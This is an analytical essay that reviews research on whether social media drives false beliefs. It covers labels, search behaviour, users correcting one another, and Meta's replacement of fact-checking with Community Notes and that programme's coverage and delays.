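If social media were a minor source of false beliefs, even labeling every false post would matter little for public opinion. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between social media use and false beliefs. They followed one panel of Americans through the 2020 election and another during the pandemic, from December 2020 to June 2021. The pandemic panel began with 1,200 people, who answered seven monthly surveys and let the polling company YouGov track their browsing and app use.

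Before each wave, the researchers chose news stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media and turned them into true and false statements for participants to judge. Each person received a score for telling true from false, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The average was about 0.75. The statistical model compared people with themselves over time, so that lasting differences between heavy and light users would not distort the result.

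The researchers found no significant link between tracked use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and the scores in either panel. In the pandemic panel, people who reported using YouTube or Twitter more did slightly better, but this difference disappeared when they used the tracking data instead of self-reports.

If more time on Facebook doesn't make people worse at recognising false claims, labels there have limited room to make the average person better at it. But the study is weaker evidence about labels than it may seem, because Facebook was already labelling and deleting false claims about COVID-19 throughout the pandemic panel, and Rosen announced a broader list of banned vaccine claims in February 2021. Without these measures, scores might have fallen with more use. Time on a platform is also a crude measure of exposure to falsehoods, since an hour of family photos counts the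 same as an hour in an anti-vaccination group.

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, measured exposure to such sources directly, with Meta's cooperation. Sources that repeatedly published misinformation supplied 1.1% of what the median American adult saw on Facebook, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. For about three months around the 2020 election, the researchers also removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. This reduced exposure by around 70% but had no measurable effect on belief in false claims or on the ability to tell true from false.

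Removing posts is a stronger measure than labelling them, so this result also suggests that labels have small effects across a population. However, Meta had emergency election measures in place for everyone at the time, and the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. It also didn't supply any corrections. Labels mark specific claims as false, and Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Debunking fake news on social media*, found that fact-checks mainly affect belief in the claim they address. Labels could therefore change beliefs about a particular rumour, such as a fake cure, without improving people's general ability to recognise false news. The minority who see most of the false posts would have the most to gain. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found no effect among heavily exposed users either, but their estimates for that group were less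 precise.

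## What should platforms do, and what have they done since?

Geeng and colleagues recommended that platforms label many more false posts, redesign their banners, support the checking people already do and make it easier for users to correct each other. Later evidence mostly supports more labelling, but Meta has moved in the opposite direction in the United States, where it ended third-party fact-checking in April 2025 and now relies on Community Notes, which users write. The researchers had wanted policymakers to have better evidence on such choices. Geeng presented the study at the US Federal Trade Commission's PrivacyCon in July 2021 (UW Security Lab, 2021).

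### More labels and better banners

Geeng et al. called for more labels because only 4.2% of people in the study had learned from a label that a claim was false. Later experiments support this recommendation. However, labeling only some false posts can make the unlabeled ones seem more accurate (the implied truth effect), which is a reason to avoid partial labeling.

The main obstacle is still the shortage of fact-checkers, who never review the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). The Board is a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. Software makes up some of the shortfall by copying labels to matching posts. Meta labelled 49.34 million pieces of content in 2025 in the European Union, where the fact-checking programme continues, according to company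 filings cited in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026).

Much less evidence supports the advice on banners. A new design could help the four people who mistook a banner for an advertisement, but it would do little for the seven who distrusted the company.

The team's second worry about banners, warning fatigue, seems to conflict with the call for more labels, since labeling more posts means showing more warnings. The increase would probably be small for most people, because repeat publishers of misinformation supplied only about 1% of what the median American adult saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. Fatigue is a bigger risk for the minority who see most of this material, because they would get far more warnings.

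### Does searching help?

Many people in the survey had learned that a claim was false through a web search or a trusted health site, and Geeng and colleagues wanted platforms to support such habits. Encouraging people to search now looks risky. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in five experiments with Americans that searching made people more likely to believe false stories, by about a fifth in most of the experiments.

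In the first experiment, 3,006 people received three popular news articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging whether each article was true. Published fact-checks were unlikely to exist so soon, so six professional fact-checkers rated the articles at the same time, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct. People encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points, or 19%, more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

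In the next three experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. One, in June 2020, used only articles about COVID-19. The share of people who believed a false or misleading article rose by 6.7 points, from about a third to about 40%, while belief in true articles did not rise significantly. Another experiment repeated the test three to six months after the articles came out, when fact-checks had had time to appear, and the effect was almost the same.

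These three experiments had no group that judged the articles twice without searching, so a second look may account for some of the change. The fifth experiment, like the first, compared separate groups. It found a larger effect, 10.7 points, and recorded the Google results people saw. When people searched about a false or misleading article, 38% got at least one unreliable news source, compared with 15% for true articles. The increase in belief appeared among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sources. People who saw only very reliable sources were neither more nor less likely to believe the article than people who hadn't searched. The researchers did not control which results people got, so those with poor results may have differed in other ways.

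The wording of a search strongly affected whether it returned unreliable sources. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable source, while none of the searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searches for it led people to sites that repeated the story.

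The survey could not have detected this problem because it excluded false claims that people still believed, including any that a search had led them to believe.

Platforms would therefore do better to link to a specific rebuttal than to tell people to look up a claim themselves. Facebook's label already did this by linking to the fact-checker's article. The last experiment dates from August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it doesn't show whether asking a chatbot works better. A chatbot that searches the web using the wording of a false headline could find the same unreliable pages.

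### Users correcting each other

Of the 238 survey respondents who described what they did after noticing that someone had shared a false claim about COVID-19, 54.6% did nothing. Geeng and colleagues report that 35.3% made a correction, the sum of the 18.5% who did so publicly and the 16.8% who did so privately. But the answers add up to 249, so some people chose more than one. If all 11 extra answers came from people who made both public and private corrections, the share who made a correction would be 30.7%.

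People were slightly less likely to act when the mistake was their own. Among 103 who had believed a false claim, 27.2% shared the correction and 57.3% did nothing. Two removed a post they had shared, but the researchers did not report how many had shared one.

Geeng and colleagues suggested testing ways to make corrections easier, but had not asked why people stayed silent. People who stay silent may still feel a duty to respond. King, Phillips and Carley (2025), in *A path forward on online misinformation mitigation based on current user behavior*, asked 1,010 American users how they responded to misinformation and how they thought others should respond. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding User Behavior in the Fight Against Social Media Misinformation* describes critical gaps between these two sets of answers.

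Malhotra, Zhong and colleagues, including Roesner, interviewed 29 people in the first half of 2022 for *User experiences and needs when responding to misinformation on social media* (2023). The interviewees included misinformation experts, community moderators and people who respond to false claims as part of their job. They described spending a lot of time checking sources and writing convincing replies. One had stopped after getting "tired of being the hall monitor". Replying also took emotional effort. People tried to build trust with strangers by listening and asking questions, and they had to control their feelings with relatives to protect the relationship.

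In the second round of interviews, the researchers showed people a mock-up of a tool that would assess a post and suggest how to respond. People wanted the tool to collect evidence for them and offer advice suited to the relationship, since a reply to a parent differs from one to a colleague. But they wanted to write the reply themselves, and one thought pasting in a ready-made expression of empathy would be disingenuous. Malhotra and colleagues warned that such tools could expose users to more harassment. Many of the interviewees were already correcting people, so their wishes may not match those of the majority who do nothing.

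Scott, Cecchinato and Warner (2026), in *From avoider to challenger*, paid more attention to people who stay silent. They combined 10 earlier interviews with a survey of 100 UK residents and a follow-up survey of 61 of them. They sorted the responses into five types. The largest group was willing to challenge a false claim, but only face to face. The second largest was unsure whether it was right to challenge people at all. Others found it impolite, or thought a distant acquaintance wasn't worth the effort. A small group was comfortable challenging people online.

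An easier way to post corrections would therefore suit only a minority. For people who find correction impolite, Scott and colleagues suggest automatic warnings from the platform, which can correct misinformation without a confrontation. On this view, labels and user corrections serve different people, and a platform that drops labels can't count on users to replace them. But the evidence is thin, because the samples were small, the larger survey asked about an imagined situation, and the researchers tested none of their design ideas.

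### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

By 2025 the platforms had dropped most of their special rules on COVID-19. Twitter (now X) stopped enforcing its policy in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta lifted its rules in the United States in June 2023, after the public health emergency there ended, and YouTube retired the last of its standalone COVID-19 policies in December 2024. According to the Oversight Board, Meta still deletes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

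Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. It began testing Community Notes in March, and about three weeks later it published the first notes and closed the fact-checking programme (Buenos Aires Times, *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*, 2026). Meta expected notes to be less biased than fact-checking and to work at a greater scale (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta plans to test community notes using an algorithm from X*).

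Users must join Meta's programme to write notes. It accepts adults who have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication and an account that is more than six months old with no record of the most severe violations. Meta admits people gradually and at random from a waiting list. Contributors can propose a note on any public, unpaid post from the United States, but must link to supporting information. Opinions and politicians' posts, which the fact-checking programme exempted, are also eligible.

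The proposed note then enters a feed where other contributors rate it as helpful or not helpful and choose a reason. Meta prioritizes recent notes and posts with many views. An algorithm based on X's software calculates whether enough people who usually disagree have found the note helpful. It infers who disagrees from how contributors rated earlier notes, and uses no information about their politics. A note with ratings from both sides can therefore pass with fewer ratings than a note that fails because its raters are like-minded. Meta does not give a fixed number of ratings a note needs, because the threshold depends on who is rating.

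If the score is high enough and the note doesn't break Meta's content rules, a banner appears at the bottom of the post, and users can click it to read the note and its source. Meta also notifies people who have already reposted the post or commented on it. Further ratings can remove the note for the next two weeks. The Oversight Board worried that organised groups could exploit this, and cited research on X in which 5–20% of raters could suppress notes they targeted. Meta told the Board it had not detected any such manipulation.

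A note does not reduce a post's reach or count as a strike against the person who posted it. The Board considered this better for freedom of expression. Meta has also given up more than the label, because a fact-checker's "false" rating made a post less visible.

### Coverage and delay

In September 2026 Meta announced that the daily volume of notes in the United States was double that of the former fact-checks. A spokesperson told Indicator this meant that twice as many posts were labelled on a given day.

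The claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's other figures. Contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes by then, or roughly 100 a day since April 2025. If that was double the old rate, fact-checking had led to labels on only about 50 American posts a day, compared with about 135,000 a day in the European Union in 2025. Notes have probably become more frequent over time, but that could hardly explain such a gap. More likely, Meta left out the labels its software had copied to matching posts. Mündges points out that notes aren't copied this way, so every copy of a post needs its own note and ratings.

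However, counting posts may understate how many people the notes reach. Meta says more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026, which suggests that notes often appear on popular posts.

The programme does poorly on the posts that professionals choose to check. Indicator looked at Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a corrective note on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time. X lets AI systems write notes, and according to Mündges, eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Meta told the Board that it had no plans to allow AI systems to write notes.

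AFP's choices are not a neutral standard, and contributors may be doing useful work elsewhere. In the US midterms of November 2026, for example, they added notes to politicians' posts, although Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that not all of these notes were fact-checks.

Notes are also slow to appear, and few are published. In its March 2026 opinion, the Oversight Board cited an analysis of X in which notes appeared on average 65.7 hours after the original post. Another study put the average delay at 26 hours and found that only 8.3% of proposed notes were ever published. The share on Meta was about 6% in September 2025. During the 2024 riots after the Southport attack in Britain, only one of the 1,060 posts by five accounts that spread false information received a note.

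The Board concluded that delays and the low number of notes raised serious doubts about whether notes could deal with harmful misinformation. Meta had supplied only summary figures, in confidence, so the Board relied mainly on research about X and did not judge how well Meta's own notes work. Fact-checks are also slow, but once a fact-check exists, software can label later copies of the same post immediately.

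Delay may explain why field studies disagree about the effect of notes on sharing. Some research the Board reviewed found that, once attached, a note reduced a post's engagement and reach, sometimes substantially. Other research found that notes on X might come too late to reduce engagement during the early stage when posts spread fastest. Both findings can be true, because if a post gets 80% of its shares before the note appears, a note that halves the remaining shares reduces the total by only 10%.

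### Outside the United States

Meta still pays fact-checkers in other countries. It renewed their contracts for 2026 with less funding, according to media reports that the Board cites. The cuts could also weaken Community Notes, because contributors on X often cite professional fact-checkers as their sources.

Users outside the United States don't see the notes that Americans write, and Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. Mündges argues that false posts from American publishers can therefore go unchallenged abroad.

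On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Mexico, Argentina and Colombia. It left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. People can sign up as contributors, but during the test the public will not see any notes and fact-checking will continue. Meta hopes that notes will eventually make the fact-checking programme unnecessary, but it has given no date, the Buenos Aires Times reported.

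A day later, the Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. The Board was still waiting for Meta's criteria for deciding which countries were suitable, and wanted the company to release data from the United States before expanding. Mündges complained that Meta had not specified any test result that would lead it to keep professional fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.
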